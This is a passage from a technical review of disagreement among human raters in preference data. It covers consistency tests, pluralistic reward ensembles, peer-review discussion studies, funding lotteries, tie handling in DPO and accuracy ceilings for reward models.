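- A measurement artifact comes from misreading or confusion about the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference belongs in the training data even if other people disagree with it.

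They propose four consistency measures. Three compare a rater's answers to the same item at different times, in different wordings and in different orders. For a set of items $X$, the score is the share of items on which the answers $r(x,c_1)$ and $r(x,c_2)$ under two conditions differ by at most $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r(x,c_1)-r(x,c_2)|\le\tau\,\big].$$

For choices between two responses, $\tau$ is 0, and for ratings out of 100, the suggested $\tau$ is 15. The fourth measure is the correlation between a rater's answers to different items about the same value.

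In 136 of 683 pairs (20%) of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the same person scored the two exchanges at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was not fully formed. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because they based the classification on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

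Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms make the same request in different words, so comparing their ratings can show the effect of wording. On the harm scale of 0 to 100, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 and a 0 to two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

However, nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of these differences might have appeared without any rewording. The averages help show which differences came from the wording. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording mattered. Two versions of a question about security research averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. Those changes went in both directions and almost canceled out, as they would if people were simply unsure.

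Ghafouri and colleagues then used a different measure to filter out inconsistent raters. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. They split the raters at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and took a majority vote on whether the harm score passed 50. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 changed prompts with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

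The changed labels may not be better. Prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, so high variance can reflect careful judgment. A rater who distinguishes a question about preventing self-injury from a request for methods will give more varied scores, and lower ones on average, than a rater who marks anything about self-injury as harmful. This could help explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful. Some labels would also change if the developer kept a random half of the raters, so that would be a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

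Direct repeats are easier to interpret, and repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory. With 20 repeats, a consistency of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank the other annotators.

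Consistency tests also miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply that meaning consistently. They will seem to hold different values, even though clearer instructions might bring them into agreement. One way to check is to interview a few annotators about how they understand the criteria.

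### More than one acceptable answer

People with stable preferences often disagree because a question has several good answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) distinguishes this from disagreement over nearly identical responses. People asked for the best season may reasonably choose fall or summer, but a choice between "fall" and "autumn" reveals little about anyone's values.

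Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 response pairs. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with a reward model's predictions for questions with one correct answer, and 0.57 for questions with several. The correlation was about the same whether or not the responses were nearly identical.

To improve the predictions, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times. They trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the pair's scores when the ten judgments agreed. This raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several answers. Both the training and the test relied on estimates of disagreement, so the gain might not hold for users' actual preferences.

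A forced choice can also produce a losing response that nobody objected to. Chua and colleagues avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses was acceptable. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, many of them about religion, language or politics. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most raters accepted.

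The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct, shared viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with that support. More convincing evidence is that in 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt, which a forced choice would have hidden.

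The written reasons also help. On a question about using Malay in a private company, the winning response gave practical advice, but two of the three raters also accepted another that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the effect on a trained system is untested. The loss would be greatest if developers kept only one winner per prompt. Responses tied for first on 44 of the 107 prompts, so an arbitrary tie-break would often have decided the winner.

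### The dispute over subjectivity in peer review

Researchers who study peer review disagree about whether reviewers' conflicting opinions are a fault. Cortes and Lawrence, who attributed about half of the variation in review scores to subjective opinion, suggest improvements to reviewing but warn against removing its subjective element. They would prefer that the community rely less on top-conference publications when judging researchers.

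*True Peer Review* (2012) goes further and argues for celebrating reviewers' subjectivity. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, it holds that researchers' intellectual biases help them solve problems within a tradition, and that supposedly objective criteria would suppress this. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024) makes the practical argument that varied reviewers can bring new perspectives, while redundant reviews do little to help authors improve a paper. *PeerReview4All* (2018), which presents a method for assigning reviewers, includes a model with no true score, because even two very experienced researchers may disagree considerably about the same paper.

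The opposing case starts with how decisions affect authors. *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?* (2022) notes that jobs and graduation depend on publications. An author has no say in whether the conference assigns a reviewer who does not consider the paper's type of research a contribution. A study of AAAI 2022 presented at the Peer Review Congress likewise treats commensuration bias as a source of inconsistency.

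*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) calls a verdict that depends heavily on the choice of referees "closer to a noisy lottery than to a measurement". It cites a 1982 experiment in which researchers resubmitted twelve psychology articles to the journals that had published them, replacing the prestigious affiliations with invented ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review. Prejudice against unknown institutions may explain some of the rejections, since the affiliations changed along with the reviewers, and the journals' selectivity may explain others.

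The two positions are partly compatible, because reviews can contain conflicting opinions without any single opinion deciding the outcome. But a paper that half the field admires and half dismisses still needs a decision, and more reviews would only measure the split more precisely.

This debate applies by analogy to preference data, where users whose tastes differ from the majority's can lose on every contested pair. Reliability weights can make this worse.

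### Three ways to record a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. A developer can record only the majority's choice, record the split, or train separate reward functions for the two views.

| Record | What the reward model learns | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A beats B | A |
| Soft label of 0.6 | A beats B by 0.41 | A |
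| Ensemble | One function prefers A (weight 0.6), another prefers B (weight 0.4) | A for one function, B for the other |

Majority labeling gives a 60–40 split in favor of response A over response B the same label as a unanimous vote for A. The Bradley-Terry loss on that label keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B grows, so only other pairs or limits on the model stop the gap from increasing.

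A soft label records the share of raters, $p$, who prefer A. If A's reward exceeds B's by $\Delta$, the loss becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which for $p=0.6$ is smallest at a gap of about 0.41, the same gap that the Bradley-Terry loss fits to the individual votes.

The soft label preserves the size of the minority, but the trained system may still rarely or never produce B, the response the minority preferred. Choosing the response with the higher reward always selects A. In reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on the penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model was equally likely to produce A and B, and the penalty has strength $\kappa$, the ideal trained model produces A rather than B with odds of $e^{\Delta/\kappa}$ to 1. At $\kappa=1$, it produces A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. At $\kappa=0.1$, it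 produces A 98% of the time.

A soft label records how raters voted but not why they split. Before training separate reward functions, a developer would need to ask the same raters again to check that they hold firm opposing views and aren't just undecided.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a way to train such an ensemble without knowing who gave which label. Each reward function has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For any pair of responses, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer the first, and $\hat p$ the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

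$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. In the 60–40 example, the two-function ensemble has no error. A single function puts all the weight on one response, so its error is at least $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. This is because if we pick $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an expected squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

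This proves that a small ensemble exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even with one prompt and known values of $p^*$, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the soft labels, train the next on the remaining error, readjust all the weights, and repeat.

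They tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose labels come from models instead of people. On all four, two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error on new prompts than any single ordering of the responses could. The gains leveled off at around six models.

The comparison favors ensembles because it counts only which response each function ranks higher. If the test used the predicted probability instead, a single soft-label model that predicts a 60% chance of preferring A would have no error. Halpern and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the ordering largely determines how a trained model behaves. They found that the functions ranked responses differently from each other, but did not test whether users preferred the resulting systems.

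The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people either, because many different populations can produce the same pairwise splits. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favorite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favorite of half the raters. A developer who wants to know people's favorites would have to ask raters to choose among more than two responses.

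An ensemble might also contain outliers, functions that disagree with people unusually often. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the weight of outliers and on the damage from removing them, but the limit is too loose to help when people disagree a lot. A function counts as an outlier if it disagrees with people more than $\beta$ times as often as the best possible function, plus a margin, and the total weight of outliers is at most $1/(\beta-1)$. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. At $\beta=2$, the cap is 100% of the weight, and at $\beta=3$, a function would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to count as an outlier.

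### When the system must give one answer

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use an ensemble of reward functions. The system can present several views or combine them into one response, choose the function that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

If the system must choose between A and B without knowing anything about the user, always giving A satisfies the 60% of users who prefer it. Choosing randomly, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, satisfies only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$, though users who prefer B then sometimes get it. Asking users what they want could satisfy nearly everyone, but it adds a question and risks telling people only what they want to hear.

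A third response might be acceptable to both groups even if it is nobody's favorite. The 60–40 split does not show whether such a response exists, but acceptability ratings like those in the Malaysian study could help find one. The developer would still have to decide whether broad acceptance matters more than giving most people their first choice.

The developer also has to decide whose preferences the 60% should represent and whether the question is about preference or fact. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can also be biased.

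## Reconciling raters through discussion, further reviews and chance

When raters disagree but a project needs a single label or decision, its organizers can ask the raters to discuss the case, add more raters, or accept that the case is too close to call. Conferences and funders have tried all three. Discussion reliably produces agreement, but that agreement is worth little if another group discussing the same case would have reached a different answer.

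### Four panels and one pool of applications

In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had four panels discuss the same grant applications. They recruited 42 people experienced in reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and drew each panel's applications from one pool of 25 on cancer research. Three members of a panel scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half with the best scores, after which the three reviewers gave final scores and the other members added theirs. No funding depended on the results, but most participants rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones.

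The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| | Three reviewers, before | Three reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them, because the 0.23 covers all the applications, while the later figures cover only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already at chance level (−0.01) before the meetings and stayed near it afterward.

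For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' highest and lowest average scores grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after (p = 0.051). Some widening would have happened anyway, because panels discussed only applications they had scored well, which left the preliminary averages little room to differ. It is therefore safer to conclude that discussion failed to bring the panels together than that it drove them apart. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* that earlier studies of grant review and hospital care also found that discussion did not improve reliability.

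Discussion can change a panel's scores, as one application shows. Two panels gave it the same preliminary average of 3.0. In one, all three reviewers had just announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed to a 5. The other panel stayed at 3.0.

Most discussions have little effect on the outcome. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

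### Who speaks first and who is senior

Panels might reach different conclusions because members follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested this at ICML 2020 on 1,544 papers, chosen as likely borderline cases on which reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the reviewer with the highest initial score to open the online discussion and then asked the one with the lowest to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

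Not everyone complied with the requests, but enough did that the opening reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, asking the most positive reviewer to start would raise the acceptance rate by about 1 percentage point.

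In both groups, reviewers moved toward the middle during the discussion. The spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth, which makes the average look more reliable, but the average itself hardly changed. These reviewers had already written full reviews and couldn't see each other's names, so the result may not apply to a face-to-face meeting.

Showing reviewers each other's names seems to affect decisions. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions with or without names. They compared decisions on 484 papers that had both senior and junior reviewers. Decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible (p = 0.04). We can't tell from the experiment whether the senior reviewers were right, but hiding names avoids that question with little downside, since reviewers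 were no less polite without them.

People also change their scores without hearing any argument. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and then changed their own 47% of the time.

### When talking helps

Discussion should work better when one rater has noticed something the others missed and can point to it. *EditScore* (2025), which presents a reward model for image editing, reports a test of this on preference data. Four experts ranked edited images alone, and eight others worked in four pairs that talked until they agreed. On the strictest measure of consistency, different pairs agreed with each other on overall quality 90.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the single experts. The gain was slightly larger, from 82.9% to 95.0%, when they judged whether an edit had left the rest of the image unchanged, where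 a single person can easily overlook a small distortion.

Unlike the NIH panels, these pairs agreed more with people they had never spoken to. But each pair's judgment also came from two people instead of one. The study did not compare the pairs with two experts whose separate votes were combined, so it does not show how much of the gain came from talking.

Two studies of factual judgments also support discussion. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which suggests that one expert had found a contradiction the other had missed. Evaluators of medical summaries for *FactPICO* (2024) discussed their disagreements and then labelled 15 new documents independently. They agreed more on these than on the full set of documents, so they had learned a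 shared standard and weren't just deferring to each other.

### Recording the first judgment

Suppose two annotators each choose the better response 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 68% of pairs. If they discuss the rest until they agree, their final agreement is 100%, whatever happened in the discussion:

- If the more stubborn annotator wins regardless of who is right, 80% of the final labels are correct, and a second pair of annotators would reach the same label only 68% of the time.
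- If the annotator who is right always persuades the other, 96% of the labels are correct, and a second pair would reach the same label 92% of the time.

Agreement after a meeting can't distinguish these cases. An annotation project should therefore save each rater's independent labels before any discussion and report agreement on those labels. To learn whether meetings improve the labels, it can send a sample of items to a second group that holds its own meeting.

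*DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, shows how much revision can inflate agreement. Candidate annotators matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first and 92.3% after seeing the reference and revising their answers. The paper warns against reading the second figure as independent reliability. *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system for detecting suicide risk, used a riskier procedure. Its developers sent each batch back for revision until agreement passed a fixed level, which guarantees high agreement even if the labels are poor.

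*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) is a better example to follow. Two annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing each other's answers, and on one question they agreed only 65.0% of the time. After recalibration, agreement rose to 74.2% in a second round. The researchers reported both figures, ran no more rounds to improve them, and only then held a meeting to settle the 62 episodes still in dispute.

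### When another judgment is worth its cost

Another independent opinion avoids social pressure, but it costs money and often can't change the decision. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. With the NeurIPS 2014 variances, a single score has an error variance of $0.24+1.27=1.51$, so an average of three has a standard error of 0.71.

Paper A has scores of 6, 6 and 7, which average 6.33. If that average is an unbiased estimate, there is about a 32% chance that the paper's true quality is below 6. A fourth score of 4 or less would pull the average below 6 and reverse the decision. Paper B has scores of 7, 8 and 8, which average 7.67. Even a fourth score of 1 would leave its average at 6, so another review can't change the decision.

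The expected benefit of one more review depends on the distance $m$ between the average and the cutoff, and on how far the review is likely to move the average. With $n$ reviews and a standard error of $SE$, the typical movement is $s = SE/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 0.35 here. If errors are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality from a better decision is

$$s\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)-\tfrac{m}{s}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)\right)\right],$$

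where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The gain is 0.14 points for a paper exactly at the cutoff, 0.03 for paper A and practically nothing for paper B. The review is worthwhile if that gain is worth more than the reviewer's time. ICML's flags based on author rankings follow the same logic by sending extra attention to doubtful papers.

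For a preference pair, the cutoff is an even split of votes. The table compares four rules for raters who make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Judgments per pair | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1.00 | 80.0% |
| Always three labels | 3.00 | 89.6% |
| Two labels, and a third only if they disagree | 2.32 | 89.6% |
| Continue until one response leads by two votes | 2.94 | 94.1% |

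The second and third rules always produce the same label, because a third vote can't overturn a 2–0 result. The last rule uses slightly fewer than three labels per pair on average and makes 43% fewer mistakes, because it collects fewer labels for easy pairs and more for hard ones. These figures are calculations, not results from an annotation project. Extra votes would not remove a bias that the raters share.

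*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) used a procedure like the third rule to label comments about political unrest. A senior validator looked at a comment only if two annotators disagreed, and the researchers kept the original labels as well as the final one.

However, stopping early distorts the recorded votes. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, the first two will agree 52% of the time, and the record will look unanimous. A developer who wants to train on vote shares should collect a fixed number of labels, at least on a random sample. Extra labels may also do little for training, as *CharacterFlywheel* suggests in its comparison. They are easier to justify for test questions and the pairs a developer uses to evaluate a reward model, because each of those labels has to be right.

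### Drawing lots for close cases

Some cases stay close no matter how many people review them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments in working peer-review systems and concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Some funders have responded by leaving part of the decision to chance.

The simplest method is to draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. Goldberg and colleagues describe a more selective method that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses. The foundation estimates each proposal's quality and an uncertainty interval around it. If there is money for $k$ proposals, the $k$-th highest estimate becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is above the line, rejects those whose whole interval is below it, and draws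 lots among the rest for the remaining money.

In this invented example, there is money for three proposals, so the line is at 7.0.

| Proposal | Estimate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 7.9–9.1 | Funded |
| B | 7.4 | 6.8–8.0 | 50% chance |
| C | 7.0 | 6.4–7.6 | 50% chance |
| D | 6.8 | 6.2–7.4 | 50% chance |
| E | 6.5 | 5.9–7.1 | 50% chance |
| F | 5.0 | 4.4–5.6 | Rejected |

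A lottery among everyone but F could fund E and leave out A, but the Swiss method cannot, because A's interval is entirely above E's.

Goldberg and colleagues object that the Swiss method is hard to justify by its own statistical model. If the funder trusts the estimates, the best choice is to fund the top three. Funding B and C adds 14.4 points of expected quality, while funding two proposals drawn at random from the four adds 13.85 on average. They prove that a lottery can never do better than the best selection, because its expected value is an average over the selections it might make.

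Their own case for chance assumes a funder who does not trust the estimates and considers one proposal better only if its interval lies entirely above the other's. If two proposals with overlapping intervals compete for one grant, any fixed choice may be the worse proposal, while a coin flip has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever it is. Their method, MERIT, extends this to many proposals by choosing funding probabilities that maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favorable ranking the intervals allow. It never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

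In tests on synthetic data based on Swiss grant reviews and on NeurIPS and ICLR scores, MERIT matched existing methods in expected quality and beat them in the worst case. The worst-case result is unsurprising because MERIT optimizes for the worst case. The results also depend on how the funder builds the intervals. If they run from a proposal's lowest score to its highest, an option Goldberg and colleagues suggest, further reviews can widen them but never narrow them, so collecting more reviews may lead to more lotteries.

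### Near-ties in training

Unlike a funder, which can't award half a grant, a developer can give a near-tie a neutral label. Picking a winner at random would only add noise to the preference data. Developers often drop such pairs instead, as Meta did with pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested a third option, which is to keep the pair and label it a tie. One version of their method uses the Rao-Kupper model, in which a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$. If A's reward exceeds B's by $d$, then

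$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a gap of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and 25% are ties. A pair labelled as a tie pulls the gap toward zero during training, while a forced winner pushes it apart.

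For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. They then trained models with DPO, and ran a similar test on summaries:

- Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the trained models worse than training on clear pairs alone.
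- Adding them as ties, with the Rao-Kupper model or a similar one by Davidson, avoided this loss. Performance was about the same as with clear pairs alone, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model.

Training on clear pairs alone also produced strong preferences in pairs that should have been ties. On new translation pairs, rewards from ordinary DPO correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. Adding ties to the training data and using the Rao-Kupper model changed these figures to 75% and 72%.

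The experiment therefore favours dropping near-ties or labelling them as ties over forcing a winner, but its ties came from automatic scores, not from people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains reward models in a similar way and lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. Handling ties may not require a special model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that counting a tie as half a win for each side can work well for estimating strengths. In training, this is the same as a soft label of 0.5. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared ways to handle ties in ranking algorithms and found that Davidson's model did unexpectedly poorly against simple rules like this one.

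A developer could settle the question for human preferences by letting annotators declare ties and then training three reward models: one with ties dropped, one with forced winners and one with ties kept. The developer should also keep each annotator's vote, because a tie label can hide an even split between people with firm opinions.

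## Evaluating a reward model against noisy labels

A reward model that agrees with 75% of human labels could be mediocre or close to perfect, depending on how often the labelers would agree with each other. A developer therefore needs to know the highest score any model could reach on the same labels.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that every pair of responses has one underlying right label, and that each rater gives it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

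$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If raters agree 70% of the time, each gives the underlying label with probability $p$ of about 0.82. A perfect reward model always gives the underlying label, so it scores about 82% against a single rater's labels. A majority of three raters is right with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, or about 0.91, so the same model scores about 91% against majority labels. At InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, a perfect model would score 84% against a single rater's labels.

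If a model gives the underlying label with probability $g$ and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, it scores $gp+(1-g)(1-p)$ on single labels. A score of 75% then means that the model is right about 90% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly treats accuracy on aggregated human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. But the score can be too high if the model has learned a bias that the raters share, because the mistakes they have in common count as correct.

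A model's agreement with annotators can exceed the annotators' agreement with each other, which many researchers treat as the ceiling. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this with two simulated annotators who followed the same noisy rule. A model trained on their labels agreed with them at an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators, because training averaged out their random errors. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked enough of the information that the annotators used.

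### Pairs of unequal difficulty

The 82% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. The table compares that case with one in which raters always agree on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the other 60%.

| | All pairs equally hard | 40% clear, 60% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 70% | 70% |
| Three raters agree | 55% | 55% |
| Five raters agree | 36% | 44% |
| Ceiling on single labels | 82% | 70% |
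| Ceiling on a majority of three | 91% | 70% |

Majority votes do not help with the toss-ups, because there is no underlying label to recover.

In general, let $p_i$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in pair $i$. The ceiling on single labels is the average of $p_i$. Now let $d_i=2p_i-1$, which is 0 for a toss-up and 1 for a unanimous pair. Then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1+\overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling}=\frac{1+\overline{d}}{2},$$

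where the bars denote averages over pairs. Since $d$ is never above 1, its average lies between $\overline{d^2}$ and $\sqrt{\overline{d^2}}$. With 70% agreement, the ceiling can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 82%.

With three labels per pair, the vote counts alone cannot narrow this range, because both cases in the table produce the same counts. Averaging the winning side's share of the three votes gives 85% in both cases, which is too high for either, because three people often lean the same way by chance. Five labels per pair would begin to distinguish the two cases.

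*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) reports the same problem with emotion labels. With about 3.4 annotators per text and seven categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61% to 74% depending on the statistical method. Unconstrained estimates of how much of a classifier's error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%. The only claim that held under every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Inoshita also recommends estimating the ceiling from one group of annotators and scoring the model on another, since the same chance errors would otherwise affect both. If a model beats the ceiling, the ceiling estimate is probably wrong or the test labels have leaked into training.

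A ceiling may already be limiting scores on benchmarks of human preferences. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on one such benchmark, PPE-Preference. All of them, from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 60% and 70%. A low ceiling would produce such a narrow range, but confirming that ceiling would require repeated labels for the same pairs.

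### Raters who want different things

Real differences in preference can produce the same numbers as careless rating. Suppose 80% of users always want the shorter answer and 20% always want the more detailed one. Two raters will agree on 68% of pairs, and a model with no information about the user can score at most 80% on single labels, although nobody has made a mistake. A model with information about which group the user belongs to could score 100%. Labeling each pair by the majority vote of three raters would raise the first model's maximum score to about 90%, but that model would serve the minority no better.

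In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how much accuracy can depend on knowing the user. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a language model write one response that followed a rubric of what the user wanted and one that avoided it. Without information about the user, the best model they tested reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. A language model that saw the rubric agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs, so most of the first model's errors came from missing information rather than noisy labels.

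The rejected responses also received somewhat lower ratings for general quality, which probably made the test easier for models given no information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. First predicting a rubric from those questions worked better, and was often more accurate than using no information about the user.

### Testing against held-out raters

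To check whether a correction brings scores closer to the truth, a developer needs a reference to compare them with. In the ICML 2023 test of author rankings, Su and colleagues compared one corrected review score per paper with the average score from that paper's other, held-out reviewers.

Let $q$ be the score a paper deserves, $\hat y$ an estimate based on one review, and $y'$ the average of the held-out reviews. Then

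$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y')^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-q)^2\big]+\operatorname{Var}(y').$$

The measured error exceeds the true error by the variance of the held-out average. This variance is the same whether $\hat y$ is the original score or the corrected one, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. The change in measured error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the change in true error. This works for squared errors but not, in general, for absolute ones.

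The equation requires the held-out reviewers' errors to be independent of the estimate and to average zero. Discussion would violate independence, and Su and Su explain that the ICML comparison used scores from before authors replied to the reviews. Whether the errors average zero depends on how $q$ is defined. Su and colleagues define it as the average score from a very large panel, perhaps 1,000 reviewers, rather than as the paper's intrinsic merit.

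Under this definition, the method can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If everyone overrates padded reviews by 0.56 points, removing exactly this bias will move the scores away from the held-out ratings and raise the measured squared error by 0.31, even though the scores have improved.

A developer could use the same method on a preference dataset with several labels per pair, holding out one rater's choice for each pair and comparing it with the predicted probability of preferring A. The choice is recorded as 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, one reward model predicts 90% and another predicts 75%. Their true squared errors are 0.040 and 0.0025. Against a single held-out choice, their expected squared errors are 0.250 and 0.2125. The difference between the models is 0.0375 in both cases. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error of the measured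 difference would be about 0.004.

Accuracy on held-out choices is a less reliable measure of the size of an improvement. If all pairs are equally hard and raters agree with each other 70% of the time, a 10-point gain in true accuracy raises measured accuracy by only 6.3 points.

Holding out all of a rater's labels would be safer than holding out just one. Otherwise, the correction could learn that rater's habits from other pairs and predict the held-out choice for the wrong reason. PEBS, by contrast, was tested on predicting new ratings by the same people because its purpose was personal calibration. So far, only analogy supports using the held-out-rater method for reward models.

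### Three measures of a reward model

Pair accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response a higher score. Calibration measures how well the gap between the two scores predicts the share of people who prefer each response. Among pairs where the model predicts a 70% preference, about 70% of people should choose the response it favors. Developers ultimately care about the quality of the responses they get when they use the reward model to train a language model or to choose among its responses.

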